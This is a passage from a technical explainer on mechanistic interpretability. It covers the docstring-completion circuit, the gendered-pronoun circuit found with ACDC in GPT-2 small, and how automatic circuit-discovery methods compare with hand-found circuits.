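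Replacing the earlier arguments in the definition shows how the argument movers come to favour `shape`. In layer 1, head 1.4 writes information about `size` at the comma that follows it. In layer 2, head 2.0 writes that information at the position of `shape`. Patching shows what these outputs depend on and where they matter, while the attention patterns indicate that 1.4 reads from `size` and 2.0 from the comma. Heimersheim and Janiak call them "fuzzy" previous-token heads because they attend to the last few tokens and sometimes to the current one. By layer 3, the position of `shape` contains information about the name before it. Replacing `state` has a much smaller effect, so the model relies mostly on a single preceding name.

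**Replacing the names in the docstring.** Replacing `state` has no effect. In layer 1, head 1.4 again moves the relevant information, this time carrying information about `size` directly from the docstring to the last `param`. Here it attends like an induction head, from the current token `param` to `size`, which followed `param` one line earlier. Induction heads usually raise the score of the word they copy, which would make the model repeat `size`. In this circuit, the copied name instead helps the argument movers find the right place in the definition.

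For this job, head 1.4 relies on a previous-token head in layer 0, which marks `size` as the word after `param`. The three corruptions can't reveal this head because they all leave `param` in place, so its output stays the same. Heimersheim and Janiak ran a quick experiment replacing the second `param` and also checked the attention patterns in layer 0. Both pointed to head 0.2, though the researchers are less confident about this part. Replacing `param` with `arg` had misled them earlier, before they realised that the model treats `param` specially. Patching results can therefore depend on the replacement word.

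### Where the two routes meet

When layer 3 begins, the last `param` contains information about `size` from the docstring, and `shape` contains information about `size` from the definition. If the argument movers' queries at the last `param` and their keys at `shape` both reflect `size`, they will match, and the heads will attend to `shape` and copy it.

Heimersheim and Janiak inferred this match from how the heads behave and did not patch the queries and keys separately. The inference is plausible because of how attention works: information at the last position can direct a head's attention to an earlier position only through the query. The record of `size` at `shape` could in principle enter the values, but the head would then copy `size`, which is the wrong answer.

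Heimersheim later specified the circuit's edges for Conmy and colleagues' code. AutoCircuit's *Docstring official*, from the patching library that also has a version of the greater-than circuit, adds token positions that Heimersheim endorsed as reasonable. The main connections between heads and their evidence are:

| Connection | Enters as | Position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 2.0 | value | comma after `size` | patching of both heads' outputs, attention pattern of 2.0 |
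| 2.0 to 3.0 and 3.6 | key | `shape` | patching of 2.0's output, role as key inferred |
| 1.4 to 3.0 and 3.6 | query | last `param` | patching of 1.4's output, role as query inferred |
| 1.2 to 3.0 and 3.6 | key | `state` and `size` in the docstring | patching between heads, changes to 1.2's attention |

The list of edges omits heads 0.2 and 0.4 because, as Conmy and colleagues note, they make no difference when only the argument names change. Heimersheim and Janiak had no software for testing individual edges, so they tested whole heads with all their connections. Accuracy was 42% with eight heads and 58% with eleven. The later edge-level test gave worse results.

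Head 2.0 is central to this account, but automatic methods differ on whether to include it. ACDC finds it, but the search in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) does not. That search selected heads 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 3.0 and 3.6, but in layer 2 it selected only 2.3. Heimersheim and Janiak found that 2.3 attends to all the arguments in the definition without favouring the right one. A circuit with 2.3 in place of 2.0 could still make argument names more likely, but it would lack the known route by which information about `size` reaches `shape`. The search used only prompts that the model answers correctly and ranked heads by the size of their influence, whether helpful or harmful, so its omission of 2.0 is weak evidence against the original account.

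In the definition, `shape` is two tokens after `size`, but in the docstring, `pattern` is. A reader asked why the model doesn't predict `pattern`. Heimersheim and Janiak's experiments cannot show why, because a tendency to copy `pattern` would hurt predictions equally on clean and corrupted prompts.

### One head with several jobs

Head 1.4 appears in both routes, acting as a previous-token head at the comma and as an induction head at the last `param`. These might conceivably be a single behaviour that looks different in the two places, so Heimersheim and Janiak tested the head on very short prompts. Each prompt consisted of a start-of-text marker, a chosen token, three different words, and the chosen token again. An induction head should attend from the second copy to the first of the three words, and a previous-token head to the last.

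The result depended on the chosen token. With `param`, or a line break followed by six spaces, the head behaved like an induction head. With a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma and the few tokens before it. An equals sign gave a similar pattern, with less attention to the current token. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", the head attended only to the opening marker.

Heimersheim and Janiak interpret attention to the opening marker as inactivity. This interpretation is common, and *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) explains it by noting that attention weights must sum to one. A head with nothing useful to copy must still attend somewhere, and it can default to the first token.

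Head 1.4's behavior depends on more than the current token. If an equals sign replaces the last of the three words in the comma prompt, the head switches from the previous-token pattern to the induction pattern. Heimersheim and Janiak suspect that this helps with default values, as in `size=None, files="/home"`, where the token just before the comma is a value, not an argument name. The switch suggests that earlier heads influence which pattern 1.4 follows.

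In a November 2023 follow-up, researchers examined the head on ordinary text. They took 5,000 prompts from the training data and collected about 5 million rows of attention. Each row contains the head's weights from one position to all the positions it can attend to. They assigned a row to a simple behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the pattern. Attention to the previous few tokens was the most common category, followed by inactivity and rows that fitted none of the definitions.

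Many of the unclassified rows had a pattern. At line breaks followed by three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows were unclassified. The researchers believe that in most of these, the head consistently attends to an earlier line break with a larger indentation. In rare cases, they also saw it attend from the word "width" to recent arithmetic signs.

They then wrote code prompts for three of these behaviours and forced the head to attend only to the opening marker, one position at a time:

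| Behaviour | Prompts | Right top prediction, normal → ablated | Mean probability of right token, normal → ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a larger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

These figures are for the position where the head shows the behaviour. Ablating the head at any other position had little effect. The researchers chose prompts that bring out each behaviour, so the results show that the model can depend heavily on all three, but not how often it does so in ordinary text. The researchers suggest that training favours reusing a head in this way because it saves parameters, but they made little progress in explaining how the head carries out its different functions.

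A label such as "induction head" may describe a head only at certain positions in certain prompts. The way researchers divide the model can also hide a head's multiple roles. Conmy and colleagues' graph for this task combines all token positions, so it includes head 1.4 but cannot show that the head has one role at the comma and another at the last `param`.

### Position from the causal mask

When head 1.4 acts as an induction head, it has two candidates in the docstring, because `state` and `size` both follow `param`. Plain induction would weight them equally, but the head attends much more to `size`, the later one, so it must have some information about their order.

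Head 1.4 seems to depend little on the model's positional embeddings, which are vectors that differ from one position to the next. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped these embeddings for `state` and `size` before they reached the head, its attention barely changed. The results were similar when they swapped the embeddings of the whole line, and when they allowed for positional information that heads in layer 0 might pass on.

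The other source is the causal mask, the rule that a head can attend only to the current position and earlier ones. Suppose a head gives every token the same attention score. At position *t* it can see *t* tokens, so each gets a weight of 1/*t*. The opening marker gets 2.5% at position 40 and 2% at position 50. If the marker counts as much as *c* ordinary tokens, its weight is

*c* / (*c* + *t* − 1)

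which also falls as *t* grows. The amount of the marker's value vector in the head's output then indicates how far into the text the current position is.

Head 0.4 has roughly constant scores. Its largest weight by far is on the opening marker, and this weight falls with distance. To test whether head 1.4 uses this signal, Heimersheim and Janiak compared 1.4's attention in four runs: a normal run, one with the positional embeddings of `state` and `size` swapped, one with head 0.4's attention patterns at those two names swapped, and one with both changes. Swapping 0.4's patterns made 1.4 attend more to `state` than to `size`, reversing its preference, while swapping the embeddings had little effect.

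This is stronger evidence than an attention pattern alone because the intervention reversed the preference rather than just weakening it. However, it only shows an effect on where head 1.4 attends, and they do not report how much the swap changes the final prediction. The written versions of the circuit also don't fully reflect the result. When AutoCircuit's code for the set of heads separates token positions, it keeps head 0.4 only at the last `param`, while the swap experiment locates the head's effect at the two docstring names.

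Nanda had earlier seen a similar pattern in a model trained without positional embeddings. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains why the causal mask matters in such models. If every position could attend to every other, reordering the earlier tokens would not change the result, but the mask breaks this symmetry. The docstring model is unusual because it has positional embeddings and still relies on the mask for this step.

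The signal is probably coarse. In experiments from *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), models with a causal mask and no positional embeddings could learn a bias towards the start of a sequence, but not towards other positions. Under the formula above, the signal also fades with distance. With equal scores, the weight changes by one percentage point between positions 20 and 25, but by about 0.01 points between positions 200 and 205. But head 1.4 only has to distinguish a later docstring line from an earlier one, and the prompts are short.

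### Heads that help a little

Head 0.5 is a duplicate token head, which can attend to earlier copies of the current token, but this ability contributes little to the logit difference. When Heimersheim and Janiak forced the head to attend only to the current position, so that it could not link `size` in the docstring to `size` in the definition, the logit difference fell by less than 0.1. The head still shows up in most of the patching experiments, and corrupting its output can change the logit difference by up to 1.1.

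Head 0.5 therefore mostly re-encodes the current token, and later heads receive this new version along with the original vector. Comparing a later head's weights directly with the token vectors misses part of that head's input. About three quarters of the small remaining effect comes from head 0.5's attention at `size` in the docstring, which influences the keys of head 1.4. This contribution largely disappears once the heads outside the circuit are ablated.

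Head 1.2 also attends to repeated names, and seems to correct a small error in the argument movers. The argument movers attend mainly to the definition but also slightly to `size` in the docstring, which makes the model more likely to repeat `size`. Heimersheim and Janiak varied how head 1.2 divides its attention and found that only its weight on the opening marker mattered. At a name in the docstring, some of this weight goes to the earlier copy of the name instead, so the head's output there differs from its output in the definition. Changing the weight changed how strongly the argument movers attended to the docstring name.

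Head 1.2 provides a slight benefit. Corrupting its output at the docstring names lowers the logit difference by 0.12, and doing so at `shape` lowers the difference by 0.20. Corrupting its output at `state` and `size` in the definition raises the difference by 0.05. The directions of these changes fit the idea that the head directs attention from the docstring to the definition, including to some wrong names there.

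Several other heads remain unexplained. Head 2.2 seems to work against the right answer, much like the negative name movers in IOI, and removing it together with head 0.0 raised the full model's accuracy from 56% to 72%. Heads 1.0 and 2.3 seem to matter only when most of the model has been ablated, so a head's importance in a reduced circuit may differ from its importance in the full model.

### Variable binding or positional copying?

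Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* critiques the docstring circuit as a claim about variable binding, meaning that the model tracks which names belong to which arguments. It argues that the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, positional copying, in which the model copies the *n*th argument into the *n*th docstring line, and that both explanations predict the same answers on the tested prompts.

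This critique overlooks the extra arguments and wrongly places the circuit in GPT-2 small. On the example prompt, positional copying in this sense gives `state`, while matching names gives `shape`, and the model gives the name-matching answer on most prompts of this kind. The patching results also count against the critique. The corrupted docstrings have the same number of lines, with names in the same places, so replacing `size` with a random word would not affect a model that only counted lines.

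The outputs of head 1.4 at the comma and head 2.0 at `shape` must depend on the argument name itself, because they matter even though the corrupted definitions change only the names and keep every location. The circuit therefore can't be passing on only the location of `size` in the definition. In the IOI circuit, by contrast, earlier heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways language models retrieve the answer to questions such as "Who loves pie?" after a list of people and foods. A positional mechanism uses the place of the matching pair in the list, a lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find its partner, and a reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer. Name matching in the docstring circuit is closest to lexical retrieval, with `size` as the search word and `shape`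 as its partner. This works because `shape` comes after `size`, and heads can copy information about `size` forward to `shape` but not back to an earlier argument.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used a more discriminating test than random replacement. In one example, the original prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. A second prompt asks about Ann, who is now second in the list and loves pie. They patched the state at the last token of the second prompt into the original run. The model should then answer jam, the second food in the original list, if retrieval is positional, ale, Ann's original food, if it is lexical, and pie if it is reflexive.

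Using random words, Heimersheim and Janiak could show that the right answer depends on a name, but not that a different name would lead to a different answer. A comparable docstring test would take head 1.4's output at the last `param` from a prompt whose docstring has just described `files`, and insert it into the example run. If the circuit works by matching names, the prediction should shift from `shape` to `obj`, the argument after `files`.

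Even a positive result would support only a limited form of binding. This circuit ties a name to its neighbour in a list, rather than to a value as binding does in programming. It can do this without representing what `size` refers to, or its type or description. "Docstring induction" is a more accurate label, because the circuit finds an earlier occurrence of a name and copies what came next, skipping the comma.

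Completing ordinary docstrings probably involves more than this mechanism. Across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found mixtures of all three forms of retrieval. The positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of long lists but accounted for only about 20% of behaviour in the middle. In attn-only-4l, name matching and line counting agree whenever a docstring lists every argument in order, so the 75% accuracy on such prompts may depend on both, although the circuit explains only name matching.

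## The gendered-pronoun circuit, found by automatic search

For the greater-than and docstring circuits, researchers used the result of each patching experiment to choose the next. In *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, a weekend hackathon project, Mathwin and Corlouer (2023) left most of those choices to an algorithm, an early version of ACDC. Conmy and colleagues then repeated the search in an appendix to their ACDC paper and traced the route from name to pronoun.

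### A task whose answer is not in the prompt

A typical prompt is "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small should continue with "he". The tokenizer splits "isn't" into "isn" and "'t", so the model makes its prediction at "'t". In IOI and docstring completion, the answer appears in the prompt and a head can copy it. Here neither pronoun appears in the prompt, so the model has to get from "Dave" to "he" through associations it learned in training.

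The corrupted prompts begin with "That person" instead of "So Dave". Both openings are two tokens long, so the later words keep their positions and researchers can swap activations position by position.

Conmy and colleagues used 100 prompts, which they credit to the original project. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, took their sentence templates from the project's notebook and report that the project used only five examples. Both numbers are small for a task that depends on what the model knows about particular names. The circuit for "Dave" and "Sarah" might differ from the circuit for names less strongly linked to one gender.

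### How ACDC decides which edges to keep

ACDC needs a graph of the model, a set of clean prompts with matching corrupted ones, and a threshold, τ. It works backwards from the output:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save what every component sends along every edge.
2. Start with a subgraph that contains all the model's edges, and list its nodes from the output back to the input.
3. Take the next node on the list and go through the edges that enter it, starting with those from the latest layers.
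4. Remove one edge temporarily by giving the receiving node the saved corrupted value. Run the clean prompts and measure how far the subgraph's predictions now are from the full model's.
5. If removing the edge increased that distance by less than τ, leave it out for good. Otherwise put it back.
6. When all the edges into a node have had their turn, move to the next node. The edges that remain at the end are the circuit.

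If a node has lost all its outgoing edges, its inputs cannot affect the output. ACDC therefore removes its incoming edges too, which eliminates whole branches of the graph.

The distance in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If *P*(*y*) is the full model's probability for token *y* and *Q*(*y*) is the subgraph's, then

KL = Σ *P*(*y*) · ln(*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*))

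The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and ACDC averages the result over the prompts. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Here is an invented example with a single prompt, the one about Sarah, and only three possible continuations. ACDC has already removed some edges and now tests two of those that enter the output:

| Graph | "she" | "he" | Other | KL from full model |
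|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Current subgraph | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| Without the edge from head 10.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.137 |
| Without the edge from head Y | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.009 |

Removing the edge from 10.9 increases the divergence by 0.133, which exceeds the threshold τ = 0.05, so ACDC restores the edge. Removing the edge from Y adds only about 0.005, so ACDC leaves it out and starts the next test from a divergence of 0.009. ACDC would have removed both edges at a threshold of 0.15 and kept both at 0.001.

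Each edge that ACDC removes adds less than the threshold τ to the divergence, so after *R* removals the total must be below *R* · τ. For 1,000 edges and τ = 0.05 this limit is 50, which is far too loose to guarantee that the circuit behaves like the full model. Researchers therefore have to test the finished circuit separately. Mathwin and Corlouer tried several thresholds and got circuits of different sizes, including one that scored better on the task than the full model. That circuit is not faithful, because it leaves out components that normally suppress the behaviour.

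KL divergence discourages such circuits because it also increases when the subgraph favours "she" *more* strongly than the model does. A score based only on "he" and "she" can miss this. But KL divergence covers every token, so ACDC may keep an edge unrelated to gender, for example because it changes the probability of "it". Conmy and colleagues report a threshold of 0.05 for their pronoun run, presumably in KL divergence, their usual metric.

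Bhaskar and colleagues describe ACDC as a greedy search. It tests one edge at a time, given the edges it has already removed, and never revisits an earlier decision. Conmy and colleagues use a toy model to show that, at an OR gate, ACDC removes whichever input it tests first and then has to keep the other. The order of testing can therefore affect which parts a circuit contains. The order also made a difference in one of their experiments on real models, which studied induction heads.

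Testing edges one by one is also slow. Bhaskar and colleagues found that it took 18,783 seconds, or more than five hours, on one H100 processor with 200 IOI prompts. They suspect that the method's shortcuts do little harm on the pronoun task, which has only two likely answers.

### The route from name to pronoun

For the docstring task, Conmy and colleagues combined all token positions in one graph, which hid the two jobs of head 1.4. For pronouns they followed Mathwin and Corlouer and gave the name, "is", "isn", "'t" and the noun near the end separate nodes, grouping the remaining positions together. The resulting circuit therefore shows where a component acts as well as which component it is:

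| Step | Components | Position | Check in an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process the name | head 0.4, MLPs 0, 3 and 5 | name | 0.4 attends to the name itself |
| Move information from the name | heads 4.3 and 6.0 | "is" | both attend to the name |
| Process it further | MLP 7 | "is" | none |
| Carry it to the end | heads 9.7 and 10.9 | "'t" | both attend to "is" |
| Act on the prediction | MLPs 10 and 11, with 9.7 and 10.9 | "'t" | none |

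Head 0.4 attends from the name's position to that same position, so it only re-encodes the token, much as head 0.5 does in the docstring model. The outputs of head 0.4 and MLP 0 reach heads 4.3 and 6.0 partly through intermediate MLPs. They enter both the keys and the values of these heads, so they affect where the heads attend as well as what they copy.

At the end of the sentence, MLPs 10 and 11 have the largest direct effect on the output. As in the greater-than circuit, they depend on information supplied by attention heads. Heads 9.7 and 10.9 also write to the output directly. Conmy and colleagues found that MLPs matter more here than in IOI, which is plausible because this task requires retrieving information about a name rather than copying the name.

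Mathwin and Corlouer also checked the attention patterns in unpatched runs. This was useful because a search that replaces most of a model's activations might find a route that the intact model doesn't use. They also used path patching on intermediate nodes, which gave further evidence that the route through "is" matters. Conmy and colleagues summarise these checks without giving effect sizes.

The evidence for MLP 7 is weaker. Conmy and colleagues call it important because more edges enter it at "is" than enter any other node in the circuit. But the number of edges depends on the threshold, and many weak inputs can matter less than one strong one. The edge count also doesn't show what MLP 7 computes, and the pronoun circuit has no plots like those Hanna and colleagues made of what each greater-than MLP favours.

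It is also unclear whether heads 4.3 and 6.0 write the gender at "is", or write the name, with MLP 7 or a later component computing the gender from it. Both possibilities fit the same heads, edges and attention patterns. The search supports a claim about where information about the name travels, but the algorithm is still only partly known.

### Storage at the word "is"

At "'t", heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is", a word that is the same in every prompt and has no gender. They could read the name directly, as the name movers do in IOI, since a head can attend to any earlier token. Conmy and colleagues argue that a simpler tool such as a saliency map, which scores input words by their influence on the output, could not have revealed the role of MLP 7 at "is". That seems right, since the heads use the information stored at that position and not the word itself. But ACDC isn't the only method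 that could have found this role, because patching the residual stream one position at a time, as Heimersheim and Janiak did for docstrings, also shows when information moves from one word to another.

Later in 2023, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found the same kind of storage when they studied how models judge whether a text is positive or negative, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. In this pattern, which they named the "summarization motif", the model gathers information at a token that doesn't itself carry it, such as a comma, and later heads read it from there. They credit the pronoun project with the earlier observation, and Conmy and colleagues describe the pronoun circuit as early evidence of the motif.

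One of their examples, also in GPT-2 small, is a short film review ending "Conclusion: This movie is", which the model has to continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". Heads 7.1 and 7.5 write the review's sentiment at the last "movie". Later heads read it there, but they also read the original adjective and verb, so the sentiment reaches them by two routes.

Tigges and colleagues measured the size of the effect in Pythia-2.8b, a larger model. Their prompts describe one person who loves parties and another who hates them, then ask how one of them feels about an invitation. They held the attention patterns fixed and replaced the values that heads copy:

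| Values replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Words before the comma | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

The two commas thus carried about as much of the effect as all the words before them. In a variant with full stops, Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after each phrase. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them with no added text, and 1.15 times with 22 added tokens. Only six tokens separate "is" from "'t" in the pronoun prompt about Dave, so if pronouns follow the same pattern, the model should rely on the stored information even more in longer sentences.

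A similar test of the pronoun circuit would replace only the values at "is" with those from a sentence about Sarah, leaving "Dave" and the attention patterns unchanged. This would show how much of the model's preference passes through "is" and how much comes directly from the name.

It is unclear why the model stores anything at "is". One plausible reason is that a language model predicts the next token at every position. Information about Sarah helps predict the word after "Sarah is", so training favors moving that information to "is". Later heads can then reuse it, even though nothing up to that point indicates that a question is coming.

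### What "That person" takes away

Mathwin and Corlouer presented a circuit that kept 65% of the model's performance with about 5% of its pairs of heads and token positions. Nanda liked the project but thought the 5% figure made the circuit look more selective than it was, because most positions probably don't matter for this task. The prompt about Dave has ten tokens, so the model's 144 heads make 1,440 pairs, and 5% of them is 72. If only the name, "is" and "'t" matter, 72 is 17% of the 432 pairs at those positions. Some of the other pairs are easy to exclude. For example, "So" comes before the name, so no head at that position can have any information about Dave.

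Nanda's other objection is that replacing "So Dave" with "That person" removes the name as well as its gender. He expected a good part of the circuit to handle jobs that don't depend on which gender the name has, such as noticing that there is a name, expecting a pronoun and attending to the right place. Components that detect the name will therefore look important in this comparison, alongside those that detect its gender. He would have used a name of the opposite gender in the corrupted prompt, so that patching does not highlight components that only detect names.

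The two versions describe the links between "is" and the end of the sentence differently. The hackathon version emphasised a connection through the *keys*, where information at "is" affects whether heads at "'t" attend to it. This surprised Nanda, who guessed that some kind of grammatical circuit was involved. Conmy and colleagues describe the link in the later run as going through the *values*.

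We would expect the value link if the heads fetch a gender. The key link could instead result from the corrupted prompt. If heads at "'t" attend to verbs whose subject is a name, they may attend less to "is" after "That person", which would make the keys seem to matter regardless of the name's gender. In that case, corrupting the prompt with an opposite-gender name should remove most of these key edges from the circuit and keep the value edges. The same applies to the keys of heads 4.3 and 6.0 at the name.

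"That person" may not be neutral between the two pronouns either. If the model tends to predict "he" after it, patching will have little effect in sentences about Dave and a large effect in sentences about Sarah, and an average over both would hide the difference. Using an opposite-gender name instead changes the correct pronoun in every sentence, so the effects should be larger and more even.

Researchers have since compared gendered prompts in several ways:

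| Study | Clean subject | Corrupted subject | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathwin and Corlouer, Conmy and colleagues | a name | "That person" | gender, and whether there is a name |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | a name | a random other name | the name, and sometimes its gender |
| Nanda's proposal | a name | a name of the opposite gender | the name and its gender |
| Chintam and colleagues | an occupation | "man" or "woman" | gender, and whether the noun states it outright |

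Bhaskar and colleagues built 150 training prompts and 378 test prompts from the 1,000 most popular names for boys and for girls in 2000, a much broader sample than the original. But if their random replacements are evenly split by gender, about half the time the new name has the same gender as the name it replaces, so the corrupted activations still support the right pronoun. This would weaken the average effect of a gender component, so a threshold that suits one version of the task may be too strict for the other.

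### Occupations instead of names

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, the last study in the table, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) also looked for the components that make GPT-2 small choose between "he" and "she", but they studied stereotypes. The model tends to predict "she" after "The nurse said that" and "he" after "The doctor said that". Neither noun specifies a gender, so there is no right answer. The researchers wanted to find the components behind the preference in order to reduce it.

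The 5,083 prompts combine 17 sentence templates with 299 occupations. The corrupted prompts replace stereotypically female occupations with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman". This reverses the expected pronoun, as Nanda's proposal would, but it also replaces a noun that only suggests a gender with one that states it. The search can therefore find components that handle explicitly gendered words as well as those that carry a stereotype.

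Chintam and colleagues compared three methods:

- **Causal mediation analysis** replaces one head's output at a time and measures the effect on the ratio *b* = *p*(pronoun against the stereotype) / *p*(pronoun that fits it). A head's score is the average of *b*(patched) / *b*(normal) − 1. If patching a head raises the ratio from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, the head scores 1.5. They kept the ten heads with the highest scores.
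- **ACDC** used the difference between the two pronouns' probabilities instead of KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.01.
- **DiffMask+**, their own method, learns a weight for every head at once. Training rewards it for changing the pronoun, using about ten heads and leaving the model's other predictions alone.

The first method scores each head separately, which assumes that the heads' effects are independent. DiffMask+ considers combinations of heads, but it must also leave other predictions unchanged, which may lead it to select different heads. Even so, five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods. The causal mediation and ACDC lists overlapped more with each other, while four of the DiffMask+ heads appeared in neither.

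Most of the heads were in the last four layers. Heads 9.7 and 10.9 from the pronoun circuit are also in those layers, but they aren't necessarily the same heads. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the late heads carry gender information from the occupation to the end of the sentence, as 9.7 and 10.9 do.

Chintam and colleagues intervened only at the last position, so they could not have found a counterpart to heads 4.3 and 6.0. All three of their methods would miss a head that stores gender at an intermediate word such as "said". Their results are therefore not evidence for or against the idea that gender is stored at intermediate words. They also left MLPs out of two of the three searches, so most of their comparison doesn't bear on the MLPs, which are prominent in the pronoun circuit.

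To test whether the heads they found were useful targets, Chintam and colleagues trained only those heads further, on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of paired sentences, the original model rated the more stereotypical sentence as more likely 58% of the time. Training the DiffMask+ heads reduced this to 55%, while training ten random heads left it at 58%. On another benchmark, WinoBias, training the DiffMask+ heads lowered the stereotype score from 63% to 62%, while training the random heads lowered it to 61%. The heads thus affect some expressions of bias, but evidently not all.

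The circuits for occupations and names may still share many components. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) found that circuits for stereotyped and factual gender overlap heavily in two larger models, and it classed names as factual.

### A circuit for pronouns, or for grammar?

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a direct comparison in GPT-2 small. Its twelve tasks include a name task with prompts such as "After the long meeting, Sarah said that", an occupation task much like Chintam and colleagues', and three subject–verb agreement tasks, such as choosing "is" or "are". In the name task, the corrupted prompt has a name of the opposite gender, as Nanda suggested.

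To find the important components, they write five paraphrases of each prompt and compute how small changes to the model's weights would affect its performance on them. Averaging over the paraphrases reduces the influence of wording. They then look for patterns that many prompts share, and rank heads and MLPs by how much they contribute to those patterns. They use corrupted prompts only to test the ranking.

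The name and occupation tasks were similar, but Zhang and colleagues found no set of components dedicated to them. The most important components were either general-purpose or mainly used in another kind of task. For example, a small set of agreement heads raised the logit difference by 0.53 to 0.80 on the agreement tasks, by 0.95 on names and by 2.20 on occupations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small reuses its agreement machinery to link pronouns to the words they refer to.

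This fits Nanda's guess about grammar and suggests a reason for the storage at "is". The verb in "Sarah is" has to agree with its subject, so heads that connect verbs to subjects could bring information about Sarah to that position. The details fit less well, because Zhang and colleagues found no specialised heads in layers 3 to 6, which contain heads 4.3 and 6.0, and a prompt that ends "Sarah said that" can't test storage at "is".

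Part of the 2.20 may reflect a larger scale for the occupation task, since a set of general-purpose components had more than twice as large an effect on occupations (4.51) as on agreement (about 1.8). The ranking was also less precise on names than on most other tasks. Zhang and colleagues had to patch the top 20 to 40 heads to remove about 80% of the difference between clean and corrupted prompts. With a ranking from EAP-IG, which unlike theirs compares clean and corrupted prompts, 5 to 15 heads were enough. They attribute the gap to tasks whose computation is concentrated in a few specific edges, so there could still be a small pronoun circuit that their method doesn't isolate.

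## What automatic search recovers, and how stable its answers are

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on greater-than and docstring completion and compared its circuits with the ones people had already found by hand. No such comparison was possible for ACDC's pronoun result, because nobody had traced that circuit by hand.

### Finding known circuits again

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 are in the circuit found by hand, and they cover all five component types that Conmy and colleagues distinguish in it. One route runs from MLP 0 through heads in the middle layers to the late MLPs, as Hanna and colleagues described.

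At this threshold, all 68 edges that ACDC kept belong to the hand-made circuit. That circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version, less than 1% of the model's edges. A random choice of 68 edges would include about half an edge from the circuit on average, so chance cannot explain the match. But ACDC missed the other 194 edges, about three quarters of the circuit.

The docstring model is much smaller, with 1,377 edges. ACDC returned 34 of them at a threshold of 0.095, close to the 37 in the hand-made circuit. The heads compare as follows:

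| Heads | Original eight | ACDC | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0, 3.6 | yes | found | none |
| 1.0 | no | found | Heimersheim and Janiak added it later to improve performance |
| 1.2 | yes | missed | small supporting effect; appears at a lower threshold |
| 0.2, 0.4 | yes | missed | they matter little when only argument names change |

The last row reflects the prompts more than the search. Any method that compares the same two sets of prompts should miss them.

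Head 1.2 returned when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.005, but the circuit then had 258 edges. A user who did not already know about head 1.2 would have had little reason to single it out.

Head 1.0 is harder to judge because it seems to matter only when most of the model has been ablated. ACDC works backwards from the output and has removed most of the later edges by the time it reaches layer 1, so it may have found a head that helps the reduced circuit more than it helps the intact model.

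### Scoring a search at every threshold

A single threshold gives only one circuit, and researchers can choose it after seeing the results. Conmy and colleagues therefore ran each search at many thresholds and compared every result with the hand-made circuit, using two rates:

- **True-positive rate:** the share of the hand-made circuit's edges that the search found.
- **False-positive rate:** the share of all *other* edges that the search wrongly included.

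A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the fraction of correct edges the search includes against the fraction of incorrect edges it includes, at every threshold. The area under the curve is 1 if the search finds every correct edge before any incorrect one, and about 0.5 if it guesses.

In an invented example, a model has 100 edges, 10 of which belong to the known circuit. At a high threshold, the search returns 5 edges, 4 of them right, for a true-positive rate of 0.40 and a false-positive rate of 1/90, or about 0.01. At a lower threshold, it returns 20 edges, 9 of them right, so the rates are 0.90 and 0.12. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.91. Conmy and colleagues draw steps that keep the true-positive rate at its lower value until the next point, which gives 0.83.

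They compared ACDC with two older methods that they adapted for the purpose. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep by adjusting a weight for each of them at once. Head importance scoring estimates each component's importance from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the component's value changed slightly. The areas were:

| Method | Measure used in the search | Docstring | Greater-than | IOI |
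|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| ACDC | task measure | 0.972 | 0.461 | 0.589 |
| Subnetwork probing | KL divergence | 0.937 | 0.806 | 0.823 |
| Subnetwork probing | task measure | 0.942 | 0.812 | 0.707 |
| Head importance | KL divergence | 0.805 | 0.693 | 0.789 |
| Head importance | task measure | 0.821 | 0.706 | 0.836 |

With KL divergence, ACDC scores highest on all three tasks. The course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024) describe ACDC's docstring result as poor, but the published scores do not support this.

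A search method can have a high area under the ROC curve and still include many wrong edges, because almost all edges lie outside the circuit. A false-positive rate of 1% means about 330 wrong edges in GPT-2 small, more than the whole greater-than circuit contains, and 13 in the docstring model.

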